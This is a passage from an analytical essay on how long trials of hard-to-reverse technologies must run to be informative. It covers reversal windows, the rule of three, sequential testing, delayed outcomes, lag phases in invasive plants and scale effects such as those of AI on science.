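Neither model includes a date after which the technology can't be withdrawn, but the reasoning extends to that case. Suppose the last factory using an old method will shut in two years, and until then everyone can go back to it. Use during those two years does no permanent damage, so starting now is better under both models. If harm shows up only through use, waiting would waste the time in which people can still act on what they learn.

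The models imply different choices on the closing date itself. With Acemoglu and Lensman's figures, two years without a disaster lower the probability of one only from 20% to about 18%. Under their model, every sector should go back to the old method before the factory shuts, or someone should pay to keep it open. In Gans's model, a full period of wide use shows whether the technology is harmful, so people can keep it if they have found no harm.

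An organism that spreads by itself is different because the time available to withdraw it starts running out only on release, so postponing release uses up none of that time. Waiting makes sense if laboratory work or the passage of time can reveal the harm. If only use can reveal it, waiting achieves nothing, and a confined trial is the only way to learn about the harm before release.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning in one model. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology that it can never scale back, and a regulator does not know what the firm knows or how much the firm cares about harm to others. They show that the regulator's best protection against the worst case is to cap how far the firm can expand in each period and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. The regulator will also still want to enforce this cap later. The cap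 stops the firm from expanding faster than the public evidence justifies, but lets it go more slowly if it has private doubts.

This approach is attractive when nobody can withdraw a technology but somebody can limit its growth. A regulator can limit the number of reactors or licensed users, but not the number of copies of a file that people have already downloaded.

### When a trial is worth its cost

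Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, gives a formal condition for choosing a pilot over waiting. A firm can adopt AI now, wait for better models, or run a pilot that teaches it how to use them. The pilot is better than waiting if and only if

cost of the pilot ≤ discounted expected increase in the value of the later decision

In one of Tewari's examples, a pilot that costs 0.12 raises the value of the later decision by about 0.22, so the firm should run it. If the firm expects slower progress in AI, the same pilot adds less than 0.02 and isn't worth its cost. The numbers are illustrative and in arbitrary units. The model covers a single firm without competitors. Tewari works at an investment firm that specialises in AI and discloses that he may hold investments affected by the subject.

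His pilot builds skills rather than testing for harm to others, but the same condition applies to trials that do. A trial must also be worth more than immediate deployment, as Tewari's fuller version of the rule requires. In the government's example, where any use reveals the harm, the trial is worth $19.5 million more than waiting but only $9.5 million more than deploying at once, so the government should pay no more than $9.5 million to run it. Even an informative trial is worth nothing if its result would not change anyone's decision.

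### What delay costs

The fifth premise of the argument for a trial is that the trial is worth its cost and the delay. This premise is weakest for a treatment that saves lives. Suppose a new drug has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives a month and a 10% chance of causing 500 extra deaths a month. A year-long trial that keeps the drug from everyone else would then do far more harm than good. The delay would lead to an expected 10,800 deaths that the drug would have prevented, while using the drug at once would cause an expected 1,200 extra deaths if doctors took two years to notice and stop any harm.

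The result depends heavily on the odds of harm and on whether the drug can be withdrawn. If the drug is as likely to harm as to help, running the trial and using the drug at once have the same expected loss, 6,000 lives. If a harmful drug could not be withdrawn and went on killing 500 people a month for 30 years, the expected toll of using it at once would be 18,000 even at the original odds, and the trial would be worth the delay. People who cite lives lost to delay are often thinking of products that doctors can stop prescribing, so their argument is weaker for treatments that spread or persist.

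Delays can also last much longer than it takes to gather evidence. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, describe how the US communications regulator restricted FM radio in the 1930s after RCA, the dominant firm in AM, warned that FM would interfere with existing stations and with television. The public missed out for well over a decade on a better technology, from which RCA later profited.

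Callander and Li use a model to explain why a regulator might listen to such a firm. They consider innovations that are hard to reverse and impossible to test on a small scale, so the regulator has to rely on what firms say. New entrants want approval whenever they would profit, whatever the harm, so their advice carries little information. The incumbent has more to lose from a bad change and is more credible, but it recommends approval only if it expects to win the new market, which is less likely when it has more competitors. Competition can therefore leave the regulator with less information and lead it to approve fewer innovations.

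This is another reason to run a trial where one is possible, since direct evidence makes a regulator less dependent on the incumbent's word. A regulator that simply waits may learn very little, because the firms that know most have no reason to share what they know.

Even the prospect of stricter rules may discourage innovation. Gans cites a finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of liability law became possible. The effect is large, but fewer patents do not necessarily mean fewer treatments, and a lawsuit burdens firms differently from a trial with an end date. The finding also complicates Gans's own advice in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) that making firms pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting a technology in advance. Liability gives firms a reason to be careful, but after the closing date it can only compensate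 the victims.

A rival may deploy the technology anyway. Suppose that, in the government's example, another country might do so during the year of waiting, with the same permanent effects on everyone. If both countries share the later gains, waiting is still better as long as the chance that the other country deploys is below one half. If the rival keeps all the gains and everyone shares the harm, that chance must be below one in six. Tewari treats competition similarly, by subtracting an amount from the value of waiting and of a pilot, but he assumes this amount rather than estimating it. For AI models, it depends on how quickly competitors catch up.

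Those who wait can also learn from a rival's deployment, as California learned from the Mediterranean's experience with *Caulerpa taxifolia*. This gives each country or firm a reason to let others go first, and *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) notes that they may delay too long, because those who act early inform everyone else without being paid for it. The same is true of those who run trials with public results, which is a good argument for governments to pay for some of these trials. But if the technology spreads across borders, a rival's release ends everyone's chance to try it while it can still be withdrawn, so those who waited have gained nothing.

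### Precaution and speed

In the government's example, waiting is the better choice even though the technology is probably harmless, because a year's delay usually loses only a year of benefits, while an irreversible mistake loses everything that follows. The people who decide also often shouldn't be trusted with the timing. Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms adopt too early when they bear only part of the damage, and that the sectors they start with may be the most dangerous. Waiting may also make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that slower scaling gives people a chance to write rules and develop remedies, even if they learn nothing new about the risk.

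Advocates of speed can answer that delay can also have irreversible effects. Patients may die waiting for a treatment, and the technology already in use may be doing harm. Waiting may also entrench something worse. Gans recalls that petrol cars won out over electric ones early in the twentieth century, and that it took many decades for large numbers of drivers to start switching back. Regulators also have reasons to be too cautious. Callander and Li note that a bad outcome can get officials fired or damage their agency's reputation, and CERRE's *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026) calls for regulators to have stronger incentives to consider innovation alongside their traditional goals. If harms appear only in use, nobody can supply the proof of safety that an official may demand before deployment.

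Deploying at once is easier to justify where people can withdraw the technology easily and will notice any harm soon. Precaution makes more sense where the technology would spread without its users' help and researchers can study it in confinement. The hardest technologies to decide about are those that spread by themselves and whose harm appears only in wide use, because a trial small enough to be safe may be too small to show the harm.

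## How long a trial must run to be informative

A trial that looks worthwhile can still finish too late for anyone to use the result. Before they start, organisers can check whether the total time needed to gather evidence, make a decision and withdraw the technology fits within the reversal window.

### The timing condition

This requirement is the *timing condition*:

time to gather observations + evidence lag + time to decide + time to withdraw ≤ reversal window

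The *evidence lag* is the time between using the technology and being able to observe the effect. If a drug's side effect takes ten weeks to appear, a patient treated in week 40 provides no evidence about it until week 50. The lag adds to the trial's length only once, rather than once per patient, because the effects on earlier patients appear while doctors are still treating later ones.

Organisers can plan a trial by working back from the closing date. Subtracting the time needed to withdraw the technology gives the *last useful decision date*, the latest date on which they can decide to withdraw it and still finish before the closing date. Subtracting the time needed to decide gives the date by which the evidence must be in. Subtracting the evidence lag as well gives the date of the last use that can inform the decision. Because the closing date is usually a range, cautious organisers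 will start from its early end.

The time to withdraw ranges from about three weeks for the mussels in Darwin to six years for *Caulerpa taxifolia* in California. The time to decide depends largely on who has the authority to act.

The start of the window also matters. For a released organism, the trial and the window begin together, but a service replacing an older one may have been in use for a year before anyone proposes a trial, which leaves a year less for the trial.

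### What a clean record shows

The time needed to gather observations depends mainly on how rare a harm the trial has to rule out. Suppose people use a technology n times, independently, and see no harm. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Researchers usually reject any rate that would make this result less than 5% likely. The highest remaining rate, called the 95% upper bound, is exactly 1 − 0.05^(1/n), as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* shows.

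If a technology is used n times without a particular harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of that harm is very close to 3/n, provided n is more than about 30. This is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or complications during the boom in keyhole surgery. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a complication can rule out a complication rate above 1 in 100, but not a rate of 1 in 200. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 uses without the harm.

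The choice of 95% is a convention too. At 99% confidence the rule becomes 4.6/n, which makes the trial about half as long again.

Organisers often start from the number of uses they can manage, then work out what they can learn from it. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients because that number seemed feasible within two years. If none of them had liver problems, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But some patients develop liver problems whatever painkiller they receive, and the investigators expected about 16 cases, so they added comparison groups who had not taken the drug. The rule of three works only for harms that would be absent without the technology, or that people can confidently trace to it.

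The value of a clean record also depends on how well the investigators searched for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If monitoring catches only half of all cases, the trial needs twice as many uses to support the same bound.

The upper bound is also a poor estimate of the actual rate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance uses the rule of three to assign frequencies to some side effects reported only after a drug went on sale, which can make them look more common than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using this cautious bound in further calculations can backfire.

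For example, suppose an old technology causes harm once in 15,000 uses and a new one has caused none in 30,000. Someone who takes the upper bound of 1 in 10,000 as the new technology's rate will keep the old one. But if they considered every rate equally likely before the trial, their average estimate for the new one would now be about 1 in 30,000, half the old rate. Another common starting assumption gives 1 in 60,000. Organisers should therefore state what they believed before the trial, and use the full range of plausible rates when they decide.

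### A worked example

Suppose the reversal window for a new technology is 78 weeks from the start of the trial. Deciding takes 8 weeks and withdrawal takes 16, so the organisers must decide by the end of week 62 and have the evidence by week 54. To show that a certain harm occurs in no more than 1 in 10,000 uses, they need 30,000 uses without that harm.

| Uses per week | Evidence lag | Evidence complete | Against the week 54 limit |
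|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | None | Week 60 | 6 weeks late |
| 600 | None | Week 50 | 4 weeks early |
| 600 | 10 weeks | Week 60 | 6 weeks late |
| About 680 | 10 weeks | Week 54 | Just in time |

With a ten-week lag, only uses in the first 44 weeks can count, which is why the trial needs about 680 a week.

A trial that misses the limit can still be useful. At 500 uses a week with no lag, the organisers would have 27,000 uses by week 54, enough to bound the rate of harm at 1 in 9,000 uses. If they would make the same decision with that bound, they don't need to speed up the trial.

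A bigger weakness of the plan is that it assumes no cases of harm. If one occurs, the 95% upper bound rises from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and the organisers need some 47,000 uses to bring it down to 1 in 10,000. At 600 a week that takes 79 weeks, longer than the whole window. Even a technology with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, has about a one-in-four chance of causing at least one case in 30,000 uses. Organisers who want to be able to approve a safe technology should plan for more uses than the rule of three requires.

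More uses per week may also close the window sooner. Suppose the window closes after 39,000 uses, because each one makes people more dependent on the technology. At 500 uses a week, that is still week 78. At 600 a week, the window closes in week 65, so the evidence must be in by week 41, but gathering it takes 50 weeks. The organisers should slow down instead. At 375 a week, the window lasts 104 weeks and gathering the evidence takes 80, which leaves the 24 weeks they need to decide and withdraw. With a ten-week lag, they could run only about 265 uses a week.

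A larger trial helps if the window for withdrawing the technology closes on a fixed date, whereas a slower trial helps if the window closes because of use. Many technologies are somewhere in between. Before adding users, organisers need at least a rough estimate of how much sooner the window will close as a result.

### When observations depend on each other

The rule of three assumes that each use is an independent chance for the harm to occur, with the same probability every time. Real trials rarely meet this assumption fully. If 600 people use a device 50 times each, the trial includes 30,000 uses, but someone who has no reaction on Monday will probably have none on Tuesday. In the extreme case, each person either always reacts or never does. The trial then contains only 600 independent observations, and the bound is 1 in 200 people instead of 1 in 10,000 uses.

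For intermediate cases, survey statisticians divide the number of observations by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of uses per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's uses. With 50 uses each and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 5.9. The 30,000 uses are then worth about 5,100 independent ones, and the bound weakens to roughly 1 in 1,700. The formula is only a rough guide when the harm is very rare, but it shows how much even a weak correlation can matter.

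A trial provides less information than its number of uses suggests when those uses share a possible cause of harm. If a harm depends on how a hospital's staff set up a machine, a trial in 50 hospitals provides 50 observations, however many patients they treat. If a program has a bug that only a rare event such as a leap day triggers, all 30,000 copies may run for a year without trouble and then fail at once. Organisers can get more information from the same number of uses by spreading them over more people, sites and conditions, but this also makes the technology harder to withdraw because it has to be removed from more places.

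If developers replace the software halfway through the trial, the first 15,000 uses are evidence about the old version. The organisers may still count those uses if they can show that the change could not have affected the harm. Otherwise, they have to start again.

### Miles and driverless cars

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, in which Kalra and Paddock (2016) worked out how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 driverless cars, a larger fleet than any they knew of, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. The table gives the distance and time this fleet would need for three results, each with 95% confidence.

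| Event counted | To show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no such event occurs | To measure the rate to within 20% | To show that the rate is 20% lower than for human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
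| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

The first column of distances uses the rule of three, dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to get 275 million miles. The last column assumes that the cars are 20% safer and gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of showing it. If they were only 5% safer, that distance would rise to 215 billion miles, which would take the fleet nearly 10,000 years. Kalra and Paddock also treated the human death rate as fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Allowing for uncertainty in that rate would make the distances longer.

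"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, concluded that developers could not prove self-driving cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them. That conclusion depends on the size of the fleet. The report calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, while 2,500 cars would need six months. But a fleet of 2,500 is hard to call a trial, and if the cars were more dangerous than human drivers, the public would find out through the deaths they caused.

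The safety engineer Peter Bishop proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. In a mailing-list message about the RAND report, Bishop (2016) pointed out that driverless cars will still have seat belts and air bags, which keep many crashes from killing anyone. He read from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough to show that the crash rate was no worse than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars could drive that far in a year at 10,000 miles each.

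This is a sensible way to get evidence sooner, but it has two problems. First, a million miles is enough only if there are no crashes, and by 2015 Google's test cars had been in 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles, most of them too minor for an official report. Second, crashes predict deaths only if driverless cars crash in roughly the same ways as people do. A car that seldom scrapes a bumper but occasionally fails to see a pedestrian would do well on Bishop's measure despite a poor record on deaths, which matter most.

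Kalra and Paddock recommended simulations, tests of specific driving situations and pilot studies before widespread use. They also wanted regulators to plan from the start to gather evidence and revise their requirements. This approach suits cars fairly well because an operator can recall them or take them off the road if the evidence is unfavorable.

### Knowing that a withdrawal has worked

People who withdraw a technology also have to interpret a clean record. After a campaign against an invasive species, managers who find no survivors must decide when to stop looking. A common rule of thumb is to declare an animal pest eradicated after two years without a sighting and a weed after three to five.

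These rules are simple, but they ignore how hard anyone looked. Two years of daily searches provide far better evidence than two years in which a ranger visited twice. Ecologists have therefore developed a calculation that combines the quality of the search with how likely the campaign was to succeed:

probability that the species is gone = prior ÷ [prior + (1 − prior) × (1 − sensitivity)]

The prior is the probability, before the search, that the campaign killed every individual. The sensitivity is the probability that the search would find the species if any individuals had survived. If managers think the campaign had a 50% chance of success, a search with 90% sensitivity that finds nothing would make them about 91% sure it succeeded. If they started at 80%, a search with 60% sensitivity that finds nothing would make them equally sure.

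The required effort rises steeply with the confidence managers want. If they are already 90% confident that an area is clear, they need a sensitivity of 53% to reach 95% confidence, but 91% to reach 99%. Confidence also falls when they combine areas. If they are 95% sure of each of ten separate zones, the chance that all ten are clear is only about 60%.

These years of searching usually don't have to fit within the reversal window, because a campaign that kills nearly everything gives managers more time. Suppose crews clear a weed from 30 hectares but miss a tenth of a hectare, and the survivors double their area every year. The weed would then take about 13 years to cover 1,000 hectares, so managers could search for five years and still treat it again.

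This reasoning fails if survivors have escaped to places nobody is searching, or if seeds in the soil outlive the search. It also helps little with copied files, since people can make thousands more from one surviving copy in a day. Removing most copies of such technologies does not make withdrawal possible again, and organisers should count the time needed to confirm removal as part of the withdrawal.

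### Checking the evidence as it arrives

So far the organisers have fixed the number of uses in advance and looked at the results at the end. In sequential testing, they check the results as they come in and stop when the evidence is strong enough. The method grew out of a US Navy captain's complaint that an experienced ordnance officer could often see after a few hundred rounds that a test of several thousand was unnecessary. The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician W. Allen Wallis could not solve the problem themselves, so they took it to the mathematician Abraham Wald, who solved it.

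To apply Wald's method to the worked example, the organisers choose a rate of harm they would not accept, 1 in 10,000, and one they would, 1 in 100,000. After each use, they calculate how many times more probable the results so far would be under the higher rate than under the lower one. Each case of harm multiplies this ratio by ten, and each harmless use reduces it very slightly. They withdraw the technology if the ratio reaches 20 and approve it if the ratio falls to one twentieth.

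Wald proved that if the lower rate is true, the likelihood ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks. The chance of mistakenly approving the technology when the higher rate is true is also at most 5%. Ordinary significance tests don't limit errors this way when they are repeated, so organisers who run one every week and stop at the first bad result will reject too many harmless technologies.

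With these figures, two cases of harm in the first 17,900 uses are enough to stop the trial. At 600 uses a week, the organisers could reach that decision within 30 weeks, with plenty of time to withdraw the technology. Approval takes much longer. Even if no harm occurs, the ratio falls to one twentieth only after about 33,300 uses, in week 56, which is two weeks too late. Sequential testing can reveal a dangerous technology much sooner, but it does little to speed up proof that a harm is rare, because each harmless use adds only a little evidence.

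Businesses face a similar choice when they run a pilot before making an investment they cannot undo. The steel company Nucor built a pilot plant for a new casting process in 1989 and began to build more plants in 1992. *Acquisition of Project-Specific Assets with Bayesian Updating* (Kwon and Lippman, 2010) models a firm that watches its pilot's profits and can expand, give up or carry on. The firm's best policy is to expand when the probability that the project is profitable rises above one threshold and give up when it falls below another.

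Kwon and Lippman found that more noise in a firm's profits lengthens its pilot when there is little noise to begin with, but can shorten it when there is already a lot. In that case, the firm learns so slowly that further waiting is not worthwhile, so it settles for weaker evidence. However, the firm in their model has no deadline for ending the pilot.

### Lower standards as the deadline nears

In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu (2007) add a deadline whose date is uncertain. They wrote about how people and animals make quick decisions, but the mathematics applies to any choice between two hypotheses. In their model, each observation carries a small penalty, a wrong answer carries a larger one, and missing the deadline carries at least half the penalty of a wrong answer.

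They prove that the decision-maker should demand less evidence as time passes. Early on, the decision-maker should wait until one hypothesis is very likely. Later, the chance of running out of time grows, and another observation is worth less than the risk of waiting for it. The thresholds for accepting each hypothesis move towards each other until they meet, and the decision-maker then chooses whichever hypothesis is more likely.

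In their simulations, Frazier and Yu varied how uncertain the deadline was while keeping its average date the same. The thresholds converged earlier when the deadline was more uncertain. Organisers who know only that the window will close between week 60 and week 96 should therefore be ready to act sooner, and on weaker evidence, than those who know it will close in week 78. By the same reasoning, a better estimate of the closing date lets a trial run longer.

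Frazier and Yu assume that both kinds of error are equally bad, so at the deadline their decision-maker chooses whichever hypothesis is more than 50% likely. If keeping a harmful technology is four times as bad as withdrawing a harmless one, the organisers of a trial should withdraw the technology at the deadline whenever the probability of harm is above 20%. They can still decide on weaker evidence as the deadline approaches, but they end up favouring withdrawal.

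The result also requires that the longer the deadline has not arrived, the more likely it is to arrive soon. This fits a technology that spreads gradually, but not every political decision. Suppose a parliament may make a service permanent in its June budget, and if it does not, nobody will raise the matter again for three years. The organisers should lower their standards before June, but they can raise them again if the service is still temporary in July.

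Frazier and Yu also assume that the deadline does not depend on which hypothesis is true. This is doubtful for an organism that does harm because it spreads fast, since the window for withdrawing it will close early in the cases where withdrawal matters most. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025) studies a related problem, in which someone must decide whether to take an uncertain reward before it disappears, and how long it stays available depends on how good it is. In such cases the passage of time is evidence. If a harmful organism would probably have spread beyond control within a year, and after a year this one has not, the organisers have some reason to think it is harmless.

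### When results arrive late

Sequential testing works best when each result arrives before the next use. When results come later, people keep using the technology while the organisers wait, and a decision to stop comes too late for those users, whom statisticians call pipeline participants.

*Evaluating the impact of outcome delay on … two-arm group-sequential trials* (Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason, 2023) gives the example of a drug trial that enrols eight people a month and measures the outcome a year after treatment begins. The investigators plan to check the results after 66, 134 and 200 participants. By the time they have results for the first 66, another 96 have joined. If the first check shows that the trial should stop, those 96 were enrolled unnecessarily.

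Even a trial that uses an interim check only to adjust its size can enrol more people than it needs while waiting for results. *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay on the efficiency of sample size re-estimation* (Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason, 2026) describes a trial of the drug mepolizumab with a 32-week outcome. The investigators planned an interim check after 60 participants, and it showed that they needed 100 in all. At the average rate of enrolment, about 48 more people would have joined while the investigators waited for the results, bringing the total to about 108.

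A lag affects a trial's schedule less than it affects the number of people exposed. In their 2023 paper, Mukherjee and colleagues show that a trial with interim checks finishes sooner on average than one without, even when the delay is long. But when a technology is hard to withdraw, each pipeline use (one whose effects are not yet known) may add to the work of withdrawing it. In the worked example with a ten-week lag, there would be about 6,800 such uses at any time.

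Organisers can also pause the trial while they wait for results, which prevents the extra exposure but uses up part of the window, or they can check somewhat later. Mukherjee and colleagues found that very early checks waste the most when outcomes are slow to appear, because so much of the trial's enrolment is still to come during the wait.

Chick, Forster and Pertile (2017), in *A Bayesian decision-theoretic model of sequential experimentation with delayed response*, ask whether a sequential trial is worth running at all when results arrive after a delay. They divide a trial into three stages. At first, the investigators enrol patients but have no results. Then they receive results while still enrolling patients, so they can stop whenever the evidence justifies it. Finally, they stop enrolling and wait for the remaining results before deciding whether to adopt the treatment.

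The best design depends on how sure the investigators are beforehand that the new treatment is better or worse. If they are fairly sure, they should run no trial. If they are somewhat less sure, they may do best with a small trial of fixed size that ends before the first result arrives. If the two treatments look about equally good, a sequential trial is best. In one of the model's examples, when the delay before results arrive was halved, a small fixed trial was never the best design.

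Chick and colleagues apply the model to a real trial of stents, small tubes that hold an artery open. Its investigators enrolled 1,058 patients in about seven months and followed each for a year. Enrolment ended before any one-year results were in, so those results could not have led them to stop it early. By the model's estimate, a sequential design would have been worth about $20 million more than this one if the investigators had started with no clear preference for either stent. That estimate assumes that two million later patients would benefit from the right choice.

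The advantage of a sequential design over a trial of fixed size shrinks as more patients are enrolled whose outcomes are not yet known. Faster enrolment increases the number of these patients and so reduces the advantage. In the stent example, however, faster enrolment still raised the overall expected benefit because the decision came sooner.

In the same example, the pipeline results had at most a 3% chance of overturning the decision the investigators would have made when they stopped enrolling. This suggests that organisers close to the last useful decision date can sometimes decide without the last results and lose little. Deciding early is riskier when the harm is rare, because a single late case could change the conclusion.

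### What to do when there is not enough time

Suppose the organisers of the worked example can manage only 500 uses a week and face a 10-week lag. They would need 60 weeks of use, 10 weeks of waiting, 8 weeks to decide and 16 weeks to withdraw the technology. The total of 94 weeks is longer than the 78-week window.

Those running the trial could slow the technology's spread. If the window for withdrawal closes because the technology spreads at a steady rate, they need to lengthen its doubling time by about a fifth. Barriers, a cap on new users or partial control might achieve this. However, measures that reduce use also slow the gathering of evidence, so the best ones keep the technology from leaving the trial without limiting its use within the trial.

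Getting the evidence faster is often cheaper than running a longer trial. The organisers can add users, look for an earlier or more common sign of the harm, as Bishop proposed for cars, or recruit the people most at risk. If the harm is five times as common among those people, a rate of 1 in 10,000 in the whole population means 1 in 2,000 in the trial, and 6,000 uses without harm are enough. At 500 uses a week, that takes 12 weeks instead of 60. The organisers need good grounds for the factor of five, because the whole saving depends on it. Adding users does not help with a harm that takes decades to appear.

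They can also save time after collecting the evidence. If they agree in advance what result will lead to withdrawal, they might decide in two weeks instead of eight. A rehearsal, with staff and equipment already in place, might cut the withdrawal from 16 weeks to 10. Together these steps would save 12 of the missing 16 weeks without changing the trial.

If the window for withdrawing the technology depends on an old system, the organisers could instead pay to keep that system running for another 16 weeks. They should arrange this before the trial starts, because the old system's staff and suppliers may otherwise leave before the results are in.

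If none of this works, the organisers have to decide without a full trial. They might accept a weaker result. At 500 uses a week, 44 weeks would give 22,000 uses, enough to bound the rate of harm at about 1 in 7,300. If that would not change their decision, they should compare waiting with immediate deployment on the evidence they already have. Results that arrive after the last useful decision date are too late for the organisers to withdraw, but they may still help people elsewhere who have not yet adopted the technology.

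## Harms that appear late or only at large scale

A trial can meet the timing condition, include enough uses, and be monitored carefully, yet still miss the most important harm. Some effects appear years after a trial ends. Others appear only when many people or places use the technology, so a small trial would not produce them however long it ran.

### Plants that wait

Introduced plants provide some of the longest records of late effects. Many live in a new region for decades without causing trouble, a period ecologists call a lag phase, and then spread quickly. Robeck, Essl and colleagues (2024), in *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase*, analysed more than 5,700 time series, each following one species in one region. The series covered 3,505 naturalised plants, which are introduced species that reproduce in the wild without help. They found a lag in 35% of the invasions, lasting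 40 years on average and 320 at most. According to UC Davis' *Invasive Plant Time Bombs*, the sycamore maple in Great Britain had the longest lag. Ribwort plantain, now a common lawn weed, had the longest in the United States, at 177 years.

A plant may spread only after a lag because a small population struggles to reproduce or because better-adapted plants take time to emerge. For 98% of the species with a lag, Robeck and colleagues found that the plant grew in different climates during the lag than afterwards. This suggests that some plants spread only after reaching a climate that suits them, which a trial at a single site would not show.

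Larkin (2011), in *Lengths and correlates of lag phases in upper-Midwest plant invasions*, explains that an invasive plant is easiest to eradicate while it is rare, which is also when it looks harmless. During the lag phase, the invasion can still be reversed because the plant covers little ground. But officials have no obvious reason to pay for removing a plant that does no harm, and by the time they have a reason, the plant may be doubling its area every year or two.

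In Larkin's data, a plant's traits hardly predicted its lag. Trees had about the same average lag as grasses, and shrubs had a much shorter one. This leaves little basis for his suggestion that a slow-growing tree could serve a longer "probationary period" than an annual grass.

### Reading old specimens

Few people surveyed these plants in their early years, so ecologists infer lags from herbaria, collections of dried plants labelled with a place and date. Larkin applied a method from Aikio, Duncan and Hulme's *Lag phases in alien plant invasions* to 19,679 specimens from Wisconsin and the area around southern Lake Michigan. Because botanists collected far more in some years than in others, he divided each species' specimen count for each year by that year's count for all exotic plants. He then kept a running total of the results, which should rise in a straight line if a population stays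 the same size. The lag ends where the line bends upwards. Larkin found lags in 77% of his 257 time series, with an average length of 47 years.

The main critique of this method is by Hyndman, Mesgaran and Cousens, in *Statistical issues with using herbarium data for the estimation of invasion lag-phases*. They point out that every running total contains all the errors from earlier years, which makes the results look more certain than they are. When they analysed Larkin's data with yearly counts instead, they found lags in only 40% of the series. In data from New Zealand, the share fell from 95% to 28%. When they treated years without specimens as missing information rather than as evidence that the plant was rare, the shares fell further, to 25% in Larkin's data and 12% in the New Zealand data.

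Even a statistically clear lag can be misleading. For the coastal plant *Cakile maritima* in Australia, Hyndman and colleagues calculated a lag of 52 years, but botanists collected it in three states along the south coast during that time, so it was already spreading fast. Aiello-Lammens (2020), in *Observations of extended lag phase of nonnative invasive Frangula alnus*, found that this shrub began its steady spread across North America in about 1920, while earlier reports had put the end of its lag at about 1970. The estimated end of a lag may depend on the size of the area studied. A lag can also look shorter than it was, because a plant may arrive decades before anyone collects it.

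Lags are therefore probably common but not the norm, and estimates of their length are rough. Mesgaran, one of the critics, is also the senior author of the 2024 study, whose figure of 35% is close to those from the reanalysis. Robeck and colleagues still say they cannot rule out sampling problems.

A trial in which no harm appears is still informative. Suppose 10% of introduced plants will become invasive. Of those, 35% go through a lag before spreading, and the rest spread visibly within ten years. If the lags follow an exponential distribution with an average of 40 years, so that many are short and a few are very long, 78% of them last more than ten years. Ten years without visible spread then lower the probability that a plant will become invasive from 10% to about 3%. Another forty such years lower it only to about 1%. Organisers would do better to end the trial after ten years, keep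 inspecting the site, and set aside money for removal.

### When everyone uses it

Most trials compare people who use a technology with people who do not. The comparison assumes that one person's use does not affect anyone else's result. Statisticians call such effects interference.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and a trial gives 50 of them an AI tool that doubles their chance of success from 10% to 20%. Those 50 get ten jobs instead of five, and the other 950 applicants get 90 instead of 95. The trial shows a large benefit. But if all 1,000 applicants use the tool, there are still only 100 jobs, and everyone's chance is 10% again. Interference, in which one person's treatment affects another person's outcome, can also hide a benefit. Vaccinated people protect their unvaccinated neighbours, so comparing the two groups understates the vaccine's benefit.

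Markets and ecosystems respond to scale in similar ways. A farmer with a better crop can sell the extra harvest at the usual price, but the price falls if every farmer grows it. A bird that finds no seeds in one field can fly to the next, unless farmers have cleared the weeds there too. People also reorganise their work around a technology once it is widely used. A school that tries an AI tutor in one class will keep all its teachers, but it may hire fewer if it uses the tutor in every class.

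Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, found that AI's effects on individual scientists differed from its effects on science as a whole. The version accepted by *Nature* covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, of which 310,957 used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. But samples of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than samples of other papers, and scientists' engagement with one another was 22% lower. Hao and colleagues think the narrowing happens mainly because AI research gathers in areas that already have a lot of data.

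A trial that gave AI to a few hundred scientists and counted their papers would have found only the benefits. Some of those benefits would shrink as more scientists adopted AI, because papers compete for citations.

The study is observational, so scientists who adopted AI may have been more productive anyway, although the gap remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so a narrower range among them has hardly changed science as a whole. Most of the data also predate generative AI. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that research using AI tends to be more novel as well as more cited. Both findings could be true, since each paper can combine ideas in a new way while the papers together cover fewer areas.

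### The Farm Scale Evaluations

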